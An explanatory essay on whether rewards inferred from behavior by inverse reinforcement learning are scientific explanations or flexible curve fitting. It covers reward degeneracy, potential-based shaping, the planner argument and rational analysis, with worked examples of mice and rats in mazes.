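# Are Rewards Inferred from Behavior Scientific Explanations or Flexible Curve Fitting?

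## What inferring a reward from behavior means, and what critics say about it

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is a family of methods that use an animal's or person's behavior to infer the reward it seems to be maximizing. A researcher records some behavior, such as a mouse's turns in a maze or a taxi driver's routes through a city, assumes a mathematical rule by which rewards lead to choices, and computes which reward would have led to the recorded choices. Computer scientists named the problem, and many of them wanted to use IRL to build robots. Economists had been working on a closely related problem since the 1980s under the name dynamic discrete choice, and *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) shows that the two fields ended up with very similar equations.

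Critics complain that the search for a reward cannot fail. If, for any behavior, some reward fits it, then a good fit tells us nothing about the animal. Whether the critics are right depends on exactly what the researcher claimed and what behavior could have contradicted it.

### The parts of a decision process

Researchers usually model behavior as a Markov decision process. At each time step, the agent (the animal or person choosing) is in some situation, called the state, s, and picks an action, a. The transition dynamics, p(s′|s,a), give the probability that state s′ follows when the agent takes action a in state s. In a maze, for example, the floor plan determines which position follows each move.

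A reward function, r(s,a), assigns a number to each action in each state. In *Reinforcement learning*, Doya (2007) allows the reward to be food, water, money or any other measure of performance, so the word need not refer to a feeling of pleasure or a signal in the brain. The discount factor β, a number between 0 and 1, gives later rewards less weight. A reward t steps away is multiplied by β^t. A policy, π(a|s), is the probability that the agent takes action a in state s.

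Long-run value ties these together. The long-run value of an action is its immediate reward plus the discounted value of wherever it leads:

Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + β Σ p(s′|s,a) V(s′)

The sum is over all possible next states s′, and V(s′) is the value of being in s′, given how the agent will choose from then on.

A perfect maximizer would always take the action with the highest Q. Real animals and people vary their choices, even in what looks like the same situation, so most models assume soft-optimal choice, in which better actions are more probable but not certain:

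π(a|s) = exp(Q(s,a)/σ) / Σ exp(Q(s,b)/σ)

Here exp is the exponential function, the sum runs over every action b available in state s, and σ is the temperature, which sets how noisy the choice is. As σ approaches zero, the agent always picks the best action, and as σ grows, its behavior approaches random choice. The value of a state under this rule is V(s) = σ log Σ exp(Q(s,b)/σ), a smoothed version of the value of the best action in that state.

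In an invented example, a mouse at a junction can turn left and get a pellet worth 1 immediately, or turn right and reach a chamber with food worth 2 on the next step. The run ends after the mouse gets either reward. With β = 0.9, the left turn has a long-run value of 1 and the right turn has a value of 0.9 × 2 = 1.8. At a temperature of 1, the mouse turns right on 69 percent of runs. At a temperature of 0.2, it turns right on 98 percent, and at a temperature of 5, on 54 percent, which is hard to distinguish from chance.

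The rule does not specify where the randomness comes from. Economists usually assume that the agent always picks its best action but responds to passing influences that the observer cannot see. IRL researchers often assume instead that the agent gets a bonus for keeping its choices varied. Rawat and Rust show that the two assumptions yield the same choice probabilities, as long as the unseen influences follow a particular bell-like distribution. So a researcher cannot tell from the fit alone whether the mouse likes variety or is responding to something the researcher did not observe, such as a smell.

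### From choices back to rewards

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers a reward from a policy, or from a sample of the choices that the policy produced, taking the dynamics, discount factor and choice rule as given. This reverses ordinary reinforcement learning, which finds a good policy for a given reward.

Suppose the mouse turns right on 69 of 100 runs. Under the soft-optimal rule, the logarithm of the ratio between two choice probabilities equals the difference in long-run value divided by the temperature. If the temperature is 1, the right turn must be worth about 0.8 more than the left. That difference could come from a pellet worth 1 and a chamber worth 2, from a pellet worth 0.1 and a chamber worth 1, or from a chamber worth 0 and a left arm worth −0.8. This is a small example of reward degeneracy, in which many different reward functions make the same behavior optimal.

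An imitation model predicts actions directly from states, without inferring a reward. For example, it might predict a right turn at this junction on 69 percent of runs. Machine-learning researchers call the simplest version behavioral cloning. In *Inverse Decision Modeling*, Jarrett, Hüyük and van der Schaar (2021) class such a model as descriptive, because it captures behavior as it is, and contrast it with normative models, which specify the best behavior for a given utility function. They also remark that in the vast majority of work on imitation and reward learning, researchers use the inferred reward to copy the behavior faithfully and have little interest in the reward itself.

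That is reasonable for an engineer. The largest published application that Rawat and Rust know of is a route-preference function for Google Maps, with 360 million parameters estimated from 110 million trips. It improved the quality of recommended routes by 16 to 24 percent. Engineers can use it to recommend good routes without believing that drivers have such a function in their heads.

Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell, the computer scientists who introduced inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) in 2000, gave two motives for it that bear on science, both of which Rawat and Rust quote. One was the use of reinforcement learning as a model of how animals and people learn. A 2024 lecture from McGill University gives bee foraging and songbird vocalization as examples. If a theory holds that a bee learns to maximize a reward, someone has to specify what that reward is, perhaps nectar alone or nectar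 minus the effort of flying.

Ng and Russell's other motive was brevity. They thought a reward is often "a much more parsimonious description of behavior" than the policy. In a maze of a hundred squares, a policy needs an entry for every square, while the reward may need only one, for the square with the food. The reward also still applies if someone moves a wall, and it implies a new route, whereas the old policy sends the mouse into the wall.

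Economists rely on the same property. Denmark has long taxed new cars heavily, with little variation over the years, so there would be little data for training an imitation model to predict what Danes do when cars are cheap. As Rawat and Rust recount, Gillingham and colleagues (2022) inferred car owners' preferences under the existing tax and then computed what would happen under other taxes. They concluded that lowering the tax on new cars and raising the one on gasoline would leave most citizens better off, raise more revenue and cut emissions.

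### Two forms of the criticism

All of this assumes that the inferred reward is correct, or close to it. Critics have one logical and one practical reason to doubt this.

The logical form of the criticism, that any behavior is optimal under some reward, needs no data. In *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Amin and Singh (2016) give the simplest example, a reward that is the same in every state, whatever the agent does. Every course of action is then equally good, so all of them are optimal, including the one the researcher observed.

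Rawat and Rust also give a reward that explains the mouse's choices if it is a soft-optimal agent. A perfect maximizer may do anything when indifferent, but an indifferent soft-optimal agent would not turn right 69 times in 100. Their reward is the logarithm of the observed choice probability. For the mouse, at a temperature of 1, that means −0.37 for turning right, −1.17 for turning left, and zero for everything afterwards. The soft-optimal rule then gives exactly 69 percent right turns, so the reward fits the behavior perfectly without any reference to food.

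I think the argument is logically valid but proves less than it seems to. It works against the claim that the mouse maximizes some reward or other, because no behavior could count against that claim. But it doesn't work against the more specific claim that this mouse maximizes food, with the chamber worth twice the pellet and a discount factor of 0.9. Such a mouse has to turn right more often than left at any temperature, so a mouse that went left on 90 runs out of 100 would refute the claim. The strength of the argument therefore depends on how much the researcher specified before looking at the behavior.

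The practical form of the criticism starts from that point. Critics argue that modelers pin down too little, and so have enough freedom to fit whatever they find. The psychologists Bowers and Davis, in *Bayesian Just-So Stories in Psychology and Neuroscience*, made this charge against Bayesian models of the mind, which treat perception and thought as near-optimal inference from uncertain evidence. The modeler chooses priors (what the mind expects beforehand), likelihoods (how it takes the evidence to bear on the possibilities) and a utility function (what it gains or loses by each response). They argue that modelers can alter all three in many arbitrary ways to suit the data, which makes the models unfalsifiable. In a reply to their critics, Bowers and Davis (2012) added that different priors and likelihoods would quite likely account for the same data just as well.

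Their criticism easily applies to IRL too, although IRL was not its target. A utility function does the same job as a reward, and IRL modelers also choose what to assume about the agent's beliefs, how far ahead it looks and how noisy its choices are. If the mouse had turned left most of the time, a modeler could have given the pellet a higher reward, lowered the discount factor, or assumed that the mouse did not know about the chamber. Any of these may be true, but it is a problem if the modeler picks one because it makes the model fit the behavior.

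### Three grades of evidence

A model with many adjustable parts can overfit, which means it matches the chance features of a sample as well as its regularities, and so does well on that sample and badly on the next. A good fit to the data a reward was inferred from is therefore the weakest kind of evidence for that reward, because it may reflect only the model's flexibility. Checking the fit is still useful for ruling out rewards that fit badly.

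Predicting held-out data is a better test. The researcher fits the model to part of the data and checks it against the rest. Ziebart and colleagues (2008) did this with taxi drivers in Pittsburgh and, by Rawat and Rust's account, correctly predicted nearly 80 percent of the held-out paths. A model that had only memorized its sample would not predict that well. But the held-out trips were in the same city, and a good imitation model might have predicted them too. More data of the same kind also doesn't help with degeneracy. All three rewards that fit the mouse's behavior will still predict 69 percent right turns over the next thousand runs, and so will the reward built with the logarithm trick.

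Changed-environment prediction can tell them apart. The researcher alters the transition dynamics, the costs or the options, keeps the inferred reward as it was, and predicts what the agent will do now. Say someone lengthens the corridor to the chamber by ten steps, and the mouse has had time to learn this. The forecasts for right turns come apart:

| What the mouse is assumed to value | Short corridor | Long corridor |
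|---|---|---|
| Pellet 1, chamber 2 | 69% | 41% |
| Pellet 0.1, chamber 1 | 69% | 55% |
| Left arm −0.8, chamber 0 | 69% | 69% |

An imitation model whose only input is the junction also predicts 69 percent for the long corridor. If a mouse now turned right on four runs in ten, that would count against this model and two of the three rewards.

Rawat and Rust state the general result that rewards no one can tell apart in the original environment may imply either different behavior or the same behavior once the dynamics change. Kalouptsidi and colleagues (2021), whom Rawat and Rust cite, show that some predictions about altered conditions are the same for every reward that fits, so the success of such a prediction gives no reason to prefer one of those rewards over another. The Danish tax calculation is a forecast, and it would become evidence about what car owners want only if a government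 tried the policy and people responded as predicted.

### The order of an assessment

Anyone making or judging such a claim can follow these steps in order, because each step depends on the ones before it.

1. State the claim. Say which reward, for which agent and in which circumstances, and say what behavior would count against it.
2. Fix the auxiliary assumptions, that is, everything besides the reward that must hold before the reward implies any behavior: the agent's beliefs, its planning ability, its noise. Do this before seeing the data.
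3. Choose environments in which the rival rewards predict different behavior. No number of runs in the short corridor could have separated the three in the table.
4. Simulate agents whose rewards are known, and run the fitting method on their behavior. If it cannot recover the reward that generated the data (parameter recovery), or the comparison cannot pick out the model that did (model recovery), results from real animals mean little.
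5. Compare the reward model with its rivals on held-out data, and include an imitation model among them.
6. Change the environment, write down the prediction without refitting the reward, and only then look at what the agent does.

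## Why some reward fits any behavior

The problem is older than inverse reinforcement learning (IRL). *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) traces it to the control theorist Kalman, who asked in 1964 whether an observer of an optimal controller can work out the cost function it minimizes. Rawat and Rust (2026) still list it among the basic difficulties that economics and IRL share. Theorists know several ways to construct a reward that fits whatever the agent did. Each takes only a few lines to prove, and the proofs also show where the method fails.

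### Four recipes for a reward that fits

The simplest reward that fits any behavior is the constant reward from the previous section, set here to zero. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), Ng and Russell showed that a given policy is optimal under exactly the rewards for which the agent could never gain by departing from it for a single step. Each possible departure gives one inequality, and a reward of zero satisfies all of them because both sides are zero.

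Amin and Singh point out that the zero reward still fits an agent's behavior after any number of experiments in any number of environments. They add that a method that always recognized an indifferent agent would have to get some other agent wrong, since an indifferent agent may behave exactly like one that has preferences. They therefore count a method as successful if it finds the reward of every agent that has preferences, whatever it returns for an agent that has none.

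The zero reward only works for perfect maximizers, though. It could not explain why the soft-optimal mouse favored the right turn.

Another method assigns a reward of 1 to the action the agent took in each state and 0 to every other action. An agent that repeats its observed behavior then collects 1 at every step, the maximum possible, and any other action earns it less. The observed behavior is therefore the only optimal behavior, so requiring a reward to single out what the agent did doesn't rule this one out. Cao and colleagues note that any positive number would work in place of the 1.

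That recipe suits an agent that always does the same thing in the same state. For an agent that varies its choices, the logarithm reward from the mouse example works. At any temperature σ, it is

r(s,a) = σ log π(a|s)

To prove that it always fits, guess that the long-run value V is zero in every state. The future then adds nothing to any action, so Q(s,a) is just σ log π(a|s). Putting this into the formula for the value of a state gives

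V(s) = σ log Σ exp(log π(a|s)) = σ log Σ π(a|s) = σ log 1 = 0

because the probabilities of all the actions in a state add up to 1. The guess was therefore consistent, and Cao and colleagues prove that no other V solves the equation when the discount factor is below 1. The soft-optimal rule now gives each action a probability of exp(Q(s,a)/σ), which is π(a|s), exactly what the researcher observed. The only condition is that the agent takes every action at least occasionally, since the logarithm of zero is minus infinity.

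If long-run value is zero everywhere, the agent has no reason to prefer one place to another. This would be odd for an animal in a maze, because it would never need to look ahead and would have a separate preference for each move in each square. Together, these preferences reproduce the animal's behavior because the reward is just the policy written on a different scale.

Zero was only one possible choice for the long-run value. Cao and colleagues show that a researcher can pick any number v(s) for each state, and that the reward

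r(s,a) = σ log π(a|s) + v(s) − β Σ p(s′|s,a) v(s′)

will produce the same behavior, with v as its long-run value. The proof is the same substitution as before. They also show that every reward that fits has this form. So even someone who knew the policy perfectly would know nothing about how much the agent values being in any state.

Counting gives the same answer. A full reward table has one entry for each action in each state, which makes |S||A| entries, where |S| is the number of states and |A| the number of actions. The policy has fewer free numbers. The probabilities in each state must add up to 1, so the last one follows from the others, and |S|(|A| − 1) remain. In a maze of a hundred squares with four possible moves in each, the researcher has 400 entries with which to match 300 probabilities. The 100 left over are the values v(s), one for each square. (Having more unknowns than equations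 doesn't guarantee that a solution exists. The logarithm recipe does guarantee it, because it produces one for any fully mixed policy.)

The remaining recipe, potential-based shaping, starts from a reward that already fits and turns it into others. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, studied it because engineers often add extra rewards along the way to make a program learn faster, and sometimes find that the program has learned to do the wrong thing. According to the course notes *Reward Shaping* (2023), Porteus had proved a similar result in 1975. Take any function h that assigns a number, called the potential, to each state, and change the reward to

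r′(s,a,s′) = r(s,a) + βh(s′) − h(s)

The agent gains the discounted potential of the state it enters and pays the potential of the state it leaves. (The reinforcement learning literature usually writes the discount factor as γ, so this formula often appears as r + γh(s′) − h(s).)

Along any route, most of these additions cancel. The first step adds βh(s₁) − h(s₀). The second adds βh(s₂) − h(s₁), which becomes β²h(s₂) − βh(s₁) after discounting, and its last term cancels the βh(s₁) from the first step. In the long run only −h(s₀) remains. It depends only on where the agent started, so the total reward for every course of action shifts by the same amount and the best one remains the best. If the run ends, the potential of the final state is left over as well, so the researcher has to set it to zero or subtract it from the last reward, as *Reward Shaping* does.

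The same argument applies from any state onward. Shaping lowers the long-run value of every action in state s by h(s), so the differences between actions stay the same, and so do the soft-optimal probabilities. We can't use the agent's mistakes to tell the rewards apart either, because a policy that falls 3 points short of the best total under r also falls 3 points short under r′.

Shaping also explains where the logarithm reward comes from. Suppose a reward r fits some soft-optimal behavior π, and we shape r using its own long-run value V(s) as the potential. Averaged over the next state, the new reward for each action is Q(s,a) − V(s), which equals σ log π(a|s) under the soft-optimal rule. So this shaping turns every reward that fits the behavior, however sensible, into the logarithm reward.

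### A rat at a junction

For example, suppose a rat at a junction can turn right into an arm with food or left into an empty arm. Each run ends after one step in the arm. The discount factor is 1, so the rat doesn't mind waiting, and the temperature is also 1. The rat turns right on 73 percent of its runs.

Three researchers explain a rat's behavior using different rewards. The first assumes the rat gets a reward of 1 for food, and the second assumes it gets a reward of 1 for turning right itself. The third uses the logarithm of the observed probabilities as the reward.

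| Reward | For turning right | For turning left | In the food arm | In the empty arm | Predicted right turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food is worth 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 73% |
| Turning right is worth 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 73% |
| log π | −0.31 | −1.31 | 0 | 0 | 73% |

In each row, turning right has a long-run value 1 higher than turning left. At a temperature of 1, the rat therefore turns right with probability e/(e + 1), or about 73 percent.

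The food reward becomes exactly the right-turn reward if we shape it with a potential of 1 for the food arm and 0 for everything else, including the end of the run. Turning right used to earn 0 and now earns 0 + 1 − 0 = 1, because the rat enters the food arm. Turning left still earns 0. Eating used to earn 1 and now earns 1 + 0 − 1 = 0, because the rat leaves the food arm when the run ends.

The logarithm reward comes from a different potential, the long-run value of each state under the food reward. This value is 1 for the food arm, 0 for the empty arm and log(e + 1), or about 1.31, for the junction. The reward for turning right is then 0 + 1 − 1.31 = −0.31, the reward for turning left is 0 + 0 − 1.31 = −1.31, and the reward for eating is 0.

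One adjustable number can fit any frequency of right turns at a single junction. The example used 73 percent only to keep the numbers round. If the rat had turned right on 90 percent of runs, a researcher could have said that food is worth 2.2. If it had turned right on 20 percent, food would be worth −1.39, and the researcher would report that the rat dislikes it.

Some of the ambiguity is harmless. Amin and Singh compare rescaling a reward to counting in cents instead of dollars. A perfect maximizer behaves the same either way, and so does a soft-optimal agent if the temperature is rescaled along with the reward. But the choice between "food is worth 1" and "turning right is worth 1" matters, because these are different claims about what the rat values.

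They agree only because of how this maze is built. The shaping bonus is for arriving in the food arm. In this maze, the rat arrives there if and only if it turns right, so the researcher can rewrite the bonus as one for turning right. A bonus for arriving leaves a perfect maximizer's best policy unchanged under any transition dynamics, but a bonus for turning right is guaranteed to do so only in mazes where turning right leads to the same place.

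### Freedom in the planner

So far we have assumed that the researcher knows how the agent turns rewards into behavior, either as a perfect maximizer or as a soft-optimal agent at a known temperature. Real animals forget things and plan only so far ahead, and people also have many systematic biases, so a researcher usually has to infer how the agent turns rewards into behavior too. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, call this the planner. A planner is any rule that takes in a reward function and returns a policy, and it includes all of the agent's skill and biases.

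For any policy and any reward, some planner turns that reward into that policy. This is true because a planner can ignore the reward and always return the same policy. A rat that always turns toward the food might therefore hate food and have a planner that sends it toward the food whatever it wants.

Armstrong and Mindermann give three combinations that fit any behavior in which the agent always does the same thing in the same state:

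- a reward of zero, with a planner that always gives back the observed behavior
- a reward of 1 for whatever the agent did, with a planner that takes the action with the highest immediate reward
- a reward of −1 for whatever the agent did, with a planner that takes the action with the lowest immediate reward

Reversing both the reward and the planner in any explanation also leaves the predicted behavior unchanged. If the rat's behavior fits a love of food and a competent planner, it also fits a hatred of food and a planner that does whatever the competent one would do if given the opposite reward.

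Armstrong and Mindermann argue that preferring simpler explanations, as most scientists would, doesn't rule out these silly ones. They measure the complexity of a planner and reward by the length of the shortest computer program that outputs them, called Kolmogorov complexity. Adding one instruction to that program, to run the planner on the reward, makes it output the behavior, so no combination that fits can be much simpler than the behavior itself. But a program that outputs the behavior also needs only a few more instructions to output any of the three silly combinations, so they are about as simple as any combination that fits can be.

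Armstrong and Mindermann then conjecture that the combination people would find reasonable is more complex than that. Their example is an experiment in which the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. A reasonable account of these people has to treat this effect as a bias, not a preference, and specify how strong it is and why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree about which choices are rational, and what they say about their own values can change with the order of the questions. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that behavior alone does not contain any of this information, though they acknowledge that this part of their case is mostly qualitative.

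One reply, from 2019, is that the reasonable combination may be very complex and still be the shortest way to generate the behavior. If the rat turns right because it wants food and knows the way, the shortest program that reproduces everything it does might well contain a goal and a route planner. The silly combinations would then have to be built on top of that program, which would make them slightly longer. Another objection in the reply is that the same argument would work against physics. Physicists explain the history of the universe by initial conditions and laws. Someone could instead propose that the universe began empty, with a single law that lists everything that happened afterwards. This would add little to the program's length, yet few physicists would give up on simplicity because of it.

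*Preferences as an (instinctive) stance*, a post that defends the paper, answers that people attribute preferences to learn what someone wants so they can satisfy it, rather than to predict what the person will do. On this view, a short program may predict behavior very well without showing which part of it is the preference.

The reply weakens the conjecture, which nobody has proved, but it does much less to rule out the upside-down explanations. Reversing both the planner and the reward takes only a few extra symbols. If each extra bit of program halves an explanation's probability, as formal versions of a preference for simplicity usually assume, the food-hating rat is less likely than the food-loving one but far from ruled out. Researchers dismiss the food-hating explanation because they assume that animals are reasonably good at getting what they want. That assumption is sensible, but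 it doesn't come from observing the rat's turns. Armstrong and Mindermann call this kind of assumption normative.

### Freedom in beliefs

The modeler can also adjust what the agent believes. A rat that is certain it will find food worth 1 in the right arm will turn right on 73 percent of runs. A rat that values the food at 2 and expects to find it half of the time will do the same, because turning right is worth 1 on average in both cases.

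An animal's initial beliefs can have the same effect on its behavior as extra rewards, even while it is still learning. *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2003) compares a learner that receives shaping rewards with one that doesn't, but whose initial estimates of long-run value already include the potential. The two make the same updates throughout learning, and under a broad class of choice rules their behavior is indistinguishable. So if a rat comes to prefer the right arm of a maze unusually quickly, it may find something rewarding there, or it may have started with a high estimate of that arm's value.

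The best-known result about beliefs and losses is the complete class theorem, by the statistician Abraham Wald. The essay *Are calibration and rational decisions mutually exclusive? (Part two)* explains his framework, in which the true state of the world determines the probability of each observation, a decision rule turns the observation into an action, and the action and the true state together determine the loss. A rule is admissible if no other rule does at least as well in every state and better in some. A Bayesian rule starts from prior probabilities, updates them on the observation and picks the action with the best expected result. Wikipedia's *Complete class theorem* states that every admissible rule is equivalent to a Bayesian rule for some prior and some utility function, or to a limit of such rules. The theorem needs some technical conditions, such as a finite number of possible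 states.

In an invented example, a rat hears a rustle that may or may not be a cat, and has to decide whether to run. Under a Bayesian rule it should run when

P(rustle | cat) / P(rustle | no cat) > [P(no cat) / P(cat)] × [cost of a needless run / cost of staying with a cat]

Suppose a rat thinks a cat is there one time in ten, and staying with a cat is nine times as bad as running for nothing. The right-hand side is then 9 × 1/9 = 1. Another rat thinks a cat is there half of the time and the two mistakes are equally bad, which gives 1 × 1 = 1. Both rats run whenever a sound is more likely with a cat than without one, so they respond the same way to every sound. A researcher who finds out how loud a rustle has to be before the rat runs learns the right-hand side as a whole, but can't tell how much of it comes from fear of cats and how much from expecting them. Bowers and Davis complained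 about this freedom to make up for any change to the prior by changing how bad each mistake is.

Unlike the reward recipes, the theorem does not cover every behavior. A rat that runs when it hears nothing and stays put when it hears loud rustling would do better, whether or not there is a cat, to ignore the sound and run at random at some suitable rate. Its rule is therefore inadmissible, and no prior justifies it if the rewards are fixed. A modeler who can also change the rewards can still justify the rule by supposing that the rat prefers to stay when there is a cat and to run when there is none.

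### Where the recipes stop working

The reward recipes rely on setting a separate value for every action in every state, and the logarithm reward uses all of these values. For example, if the researcher decides beforehand that the reward may depend only on how much food is in a square, many patterns of behavior will have no reward that fits them.

They also rely on behavior from one fixed environment. If the rat starts from the opposite side of the maze, so that the food arm is on its left, the food reward and the right-turn reward predict different turns. Cao and colleagues prove a general version of this. Suppose a researcher models two agents as soft-optimal with the same reward but different environments or discount factors, and knows the temperature, the discount factors and the transition dynamics. If the two decision problems differ enough, at most one reward fits both agents, apart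 from an added constant.

The second possibility matters more for the critics' argument because it means that some behavior fits no reward. In the maze of a hundred squares, two environments give 600 free probabilities, but the researcher still has only 400 reward entries to adjust, so an arbitrary pair of policies will almost never fit. In practice, the environments also need to differ substantially. Cao and colleagues warn that if they are nearly alike, small errors in the estimated choice probabilities can become large errors in the reward.

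Cao and colleagues' result depends on knowing that the agents are soft-optimal. Armstrong and Mindermann stress that if the researcher allows any planner, observing the agents in new environments doesn't solve the problem. The rat that hates food but always chooses the plan with the lowest reward will go to the food in every maze where a competent food-loving rat would.

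## Optimality as a research method and optimality as a claim

A researcher who infers a reward usually assumes that the agent chooses the best action, or at least favors better ones. Researchers may mean different things by this assumption. Take the rat that turns right toward the food on 73 percent of its runs. One researcher may assume that the rat does as well as it can, but only to get a prediction worth checking. Another may claim that this rat values food at 1, doesn't mind waiting and chooses with a temperature of 1. A third may claim that learning or natural selection has made rats, or animals, or minds in general behave optimally.

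| Use of optimality | Example | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Research method | Assume the rat maximizes something and work out what it would do | No single experiment, but researchers may give it up if it stops leading to good predictions |
| Specific hypothesis | This rat maximizes food minus a fixed cost per step | Choices that are improbable under this reward and the stated auxiliary assumptions |
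| General claim | Learning or natural selection makes behavior optimal | Repeated failures of well-specified hypotheses, over many tasks or traits |

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) uses optimality as a method for inferring rewards from behavior. A good fit can't be evidence that the animal optimizes, because the fitting procedure starts from the assumption that it does. The inferred reward is a specific hypothesis and needs to be tested separately.

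### Rational analysis

The neuroscientist David Marr (1982) distinguished three levels of explanation for information-processing systems. As Zednik and Jäkel describe them in *Bayesian reverse-engineering considered as a research strategy for cognitive science*, the computational level covers what the system does and why, the algorithmic level covers how it does it, and the implementational level covers where in the brain this happens. A computational explanation of the rat's behavior might be that it maximizes food. An algorithmic explanation might be that the rat keeps a running average of the food in each arm and favors the arm with the higher average. An implementational explanation would identify the neurons that store those averages.

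A reward function belongs to the computational level, and many algorithms are compatible with it. The rat could also maximize food by remembering the floor plan and planning a route.

Marr recommended starting with the computational level, and the psychologist John Anderson turned this advice into a procedure called rational analysis. In *Is human cognition adaptive?* (1991), Anderson stressed that its predictions come from the statistics of the environment, whatever the structure of the mind. Lieder and Griffiths (2020), in *Resource-rational analysis*, list the six steps from his 1990 book:

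1. Specify the goals of the cognitive system.
2. Build a model of the environment to which it has adapted.
3. Assume as little as possible about its computational limits.
4. Derive the best behavior from the first three steps.
5. Check the prediction against published experiments.
6. If the prediction is wrong, revise and repeat.

Zednik and Jäkel illustrate the method with an imaginary experiment. A person sees bars and has to say whether each one belongs to category A or category B, with half of the bars in each category. The A-bars are 10 cm long on average and the B-bars 12 cm, both with a standard deviation of 1 cm. If the goal is to make the fewest mistakes, the best rule is to answer A for bars shorter than 11 cm and B for longer ones.

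Real people rarely behave so neatly. Their answers usually shift gradually from A to B, and they often favor one of the two answers. Suppose someone switches at 11.35 cm. The prediction has failed, so the researcher has to revise something. Zednik and Jäkel describe four kinds of revision, which they call tweaks:

- The person has limits the researcher left out. For example, noise in the eye may make it impossible to tell 11.1 cm from 11 cm.
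- The person has adapted to a different environment, in which short bars are more common than long ones.
- The person does the best thing by their own lights, but wrongly believes that A-bars are more common, or finds the A button easier to press.
- The person does not do the best thing, and the researcher adds random errors or a cruder rule to the model.

The first three keep the assumption that the person behaves optimally, and they leave plenty of choice. A bar of length x is exp(2(x − 11)) times as likely to come from category B as from category A, so the best place to switch is

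x* = 11 + ½ log [ P(A)/P(B) × (cost of calling an A-bar B) / (cost of calling a B-bar A) ]

Switching at 11.35 cm is optimal for someone who thinks A-bars are twice as common as B-bars. It is also optimal for someone who thinks they are equally common but minds mistaking an A-bar for a B-bar twice as much as the reverse. We can't tell from the switching point alone whether beliefs or preferences explain it, and the same problem arose with the rat that listened for a cat.

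### The loop that revises the problem

Supporters of the method think researchers learn from the sixth step. If people switch at 11.35 cm when the best place is 11 cm, the gap suggests that the researcher misunderstood the task or the person. Howes, Lewis and Singh (2014), in *Utility Maximization and Bounds on Human Information Processing*, treat such a failure as a chance to revise the theory of the person's limits. They state that the optimality assumption is "maintained (but not tested)" throughout, and that its usefulness doesn't depend on any grand claim about whether people are optimal.

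Critics object to the same step because a researcher who keeps revising until the prediction matches the data is bound to get a match eventually. Rubinov (2023), in *Circular and unified analysis in network neuroscience*, calls an analysis circular if it accepts a model for passing a test the model could hardly fail. By this definition, a rational analysis is circular if the researcher stops revising only when the model fits and then counts that fit as support.

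IRL goes through the loop much faster than Anderson's researcher, who guesses a goal and revises it by hand. A fitting program may try thousands of rewards and report only the best one, so readers of a paper on IRL never see the rewards that failed.

The loop is harmless if the researcher tests the revised model on something new. Suppose the person who switched at 11.35 cm had the A button under the left hand. One researcher thinks the left button is easier to press, and another thinks the person overestimates how common A-bars are. If someone swaps the buttons, the first explanation predicts a switch at 10.65 cm and the second predicts no change.

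Zednik and Jäkel defend the loop on the grounds that different tweaks suggest different lower-level hypotheses, about algorithms and brain processes, which psychologists and neuroscientists can test in the usual ways. If the researcher explains the gradual shift from A to B by noise in the eye, for example, physiologists can look for that noise. On this view, a computational explanation is falsifiable because the hypotheses below it are. Zednik and Jäkel therefore call the question of whether people are rational a red herring for anyone who wants to find mechanisms. The researcher starts from the optimal solution, but the mechanism may well turn out to be suboptimal.

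This defense works only if someone goes on to look for the mechanism, so it does not yet apply to a reward inferred from an animal's movements alone. Zednik and Jäkel concede that there have been few successes outside areas such as visual perception, perceptual decisions and category learning. They also found no accepted rules for choosing between tweaks to a model. One researcher can explain a gradual shift by noisy vision and another can explain it by random errors, and both explanations will fit the data.

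Hahn (2014), in *The Bayesian boom*, makes a useful distinction between vague and flexible models. It's unclear what a vague model predicts, so it's also unclear what would contradict it. A flexible model predicts different things at different settings, but makes a specific prediction at each one. Her example is Anderson's own rational analysis of how people sort unlabeled objects into categories. Before looking at the next object, the model gives it a probability of

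(1 − c) / ((1 − c) + cn)

of starting a new category, where n is the number of objects sorted so far and c is a free parameter. After ten objects, this probability is 9 percent if c is 0.5 and 47 percent if c is 0.1. The model can therefore favor a few large categories or many small ones. But researchers can run it at many values of c and compare each result with what people do. Hahn reports that Pothos and colleagues compared it with rival models this way, and some of the rivals did better.

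So a free parameter makes a model harder, but not impossible, to refute. IRL models also have free parameters, but often hundreds of them, whereas Anderson's model had one.

### Adding the cost of thinking

Anderson's third step causes problems when people's limits matter a great deal. People have little time and limited memory, and solving a problem exactly often takes more computation than any brain could manage. Predictions that ignore these limits will often be wrong.

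Lewis, Howes and Singh (2014), in *Computational Rationality*, make the limits part of the problem. Their theories consist of a machine M with limited abilities, an environment and a utility function U. The researcher considers every program the machine can run and selects the one with the highest expected utility:

P* = argmax E[U(history)], over all programs P that M can run

The history is the sequence of observations and actions that results when the machine runs the program in that environment, and argmax means the program with the highest expected utility. Lewis and colleagues took this idea from Russell and Subramanian (1995), who called it bounded optimality in their work on artificial intelligence. In the bar example, the machine could be a noisy eye that compares each length with a threshold. Each possible threshold is then a program, and the best one is 11 cm. A person with noisy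 eyesight who uses this threshold still makes more mistakes than someone with perfect eyesight, but would do no better with any other threshold.

Lieder and Griffiths developed a closely related approach, resource-rational analysis. They start from the mind that would do best over a whole lifetime, given its biological limits. Nobody could compute that, so they divide life into episodes and charge each decision for the time and effort it takes away from later ones. The best heuristic (a rule or procedure for reaching a decision) is then

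h* = argmax { E[u(result)] − E[cost(t, ρ, λ)] }, over all heuristics h that the brain can execute

Here u(result) is the utility of the heuristic's result, t is how long the heuristic takes, ρ is the amount of mental resources it uses, and λ is the utility those resources could have produced elsewhere per unit of time. Lieder and Griffiths think people already have good heuristics for most decisions through evolution, childhood development and learning, so they don't assume that people solve this equation in their heads.

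Resource-rational analysis has five steps. The researcher describes the problem and its ideal solution, assumes which algorithms the mind could use and what resources they require, finds the algorithm that best balances accuracy and resource use, compares it with data, and then revises the description of the problem or the assumptions about the mind's limits. Lieder and Griffiths allow the researcher to stop even if people still do much worse than the model, as long as the researcher has made a reasonable attempt to model those limits from the evidence. Anderson's steps don't include this option, which lets a researcher conclude that people are not making the best use of their resources.

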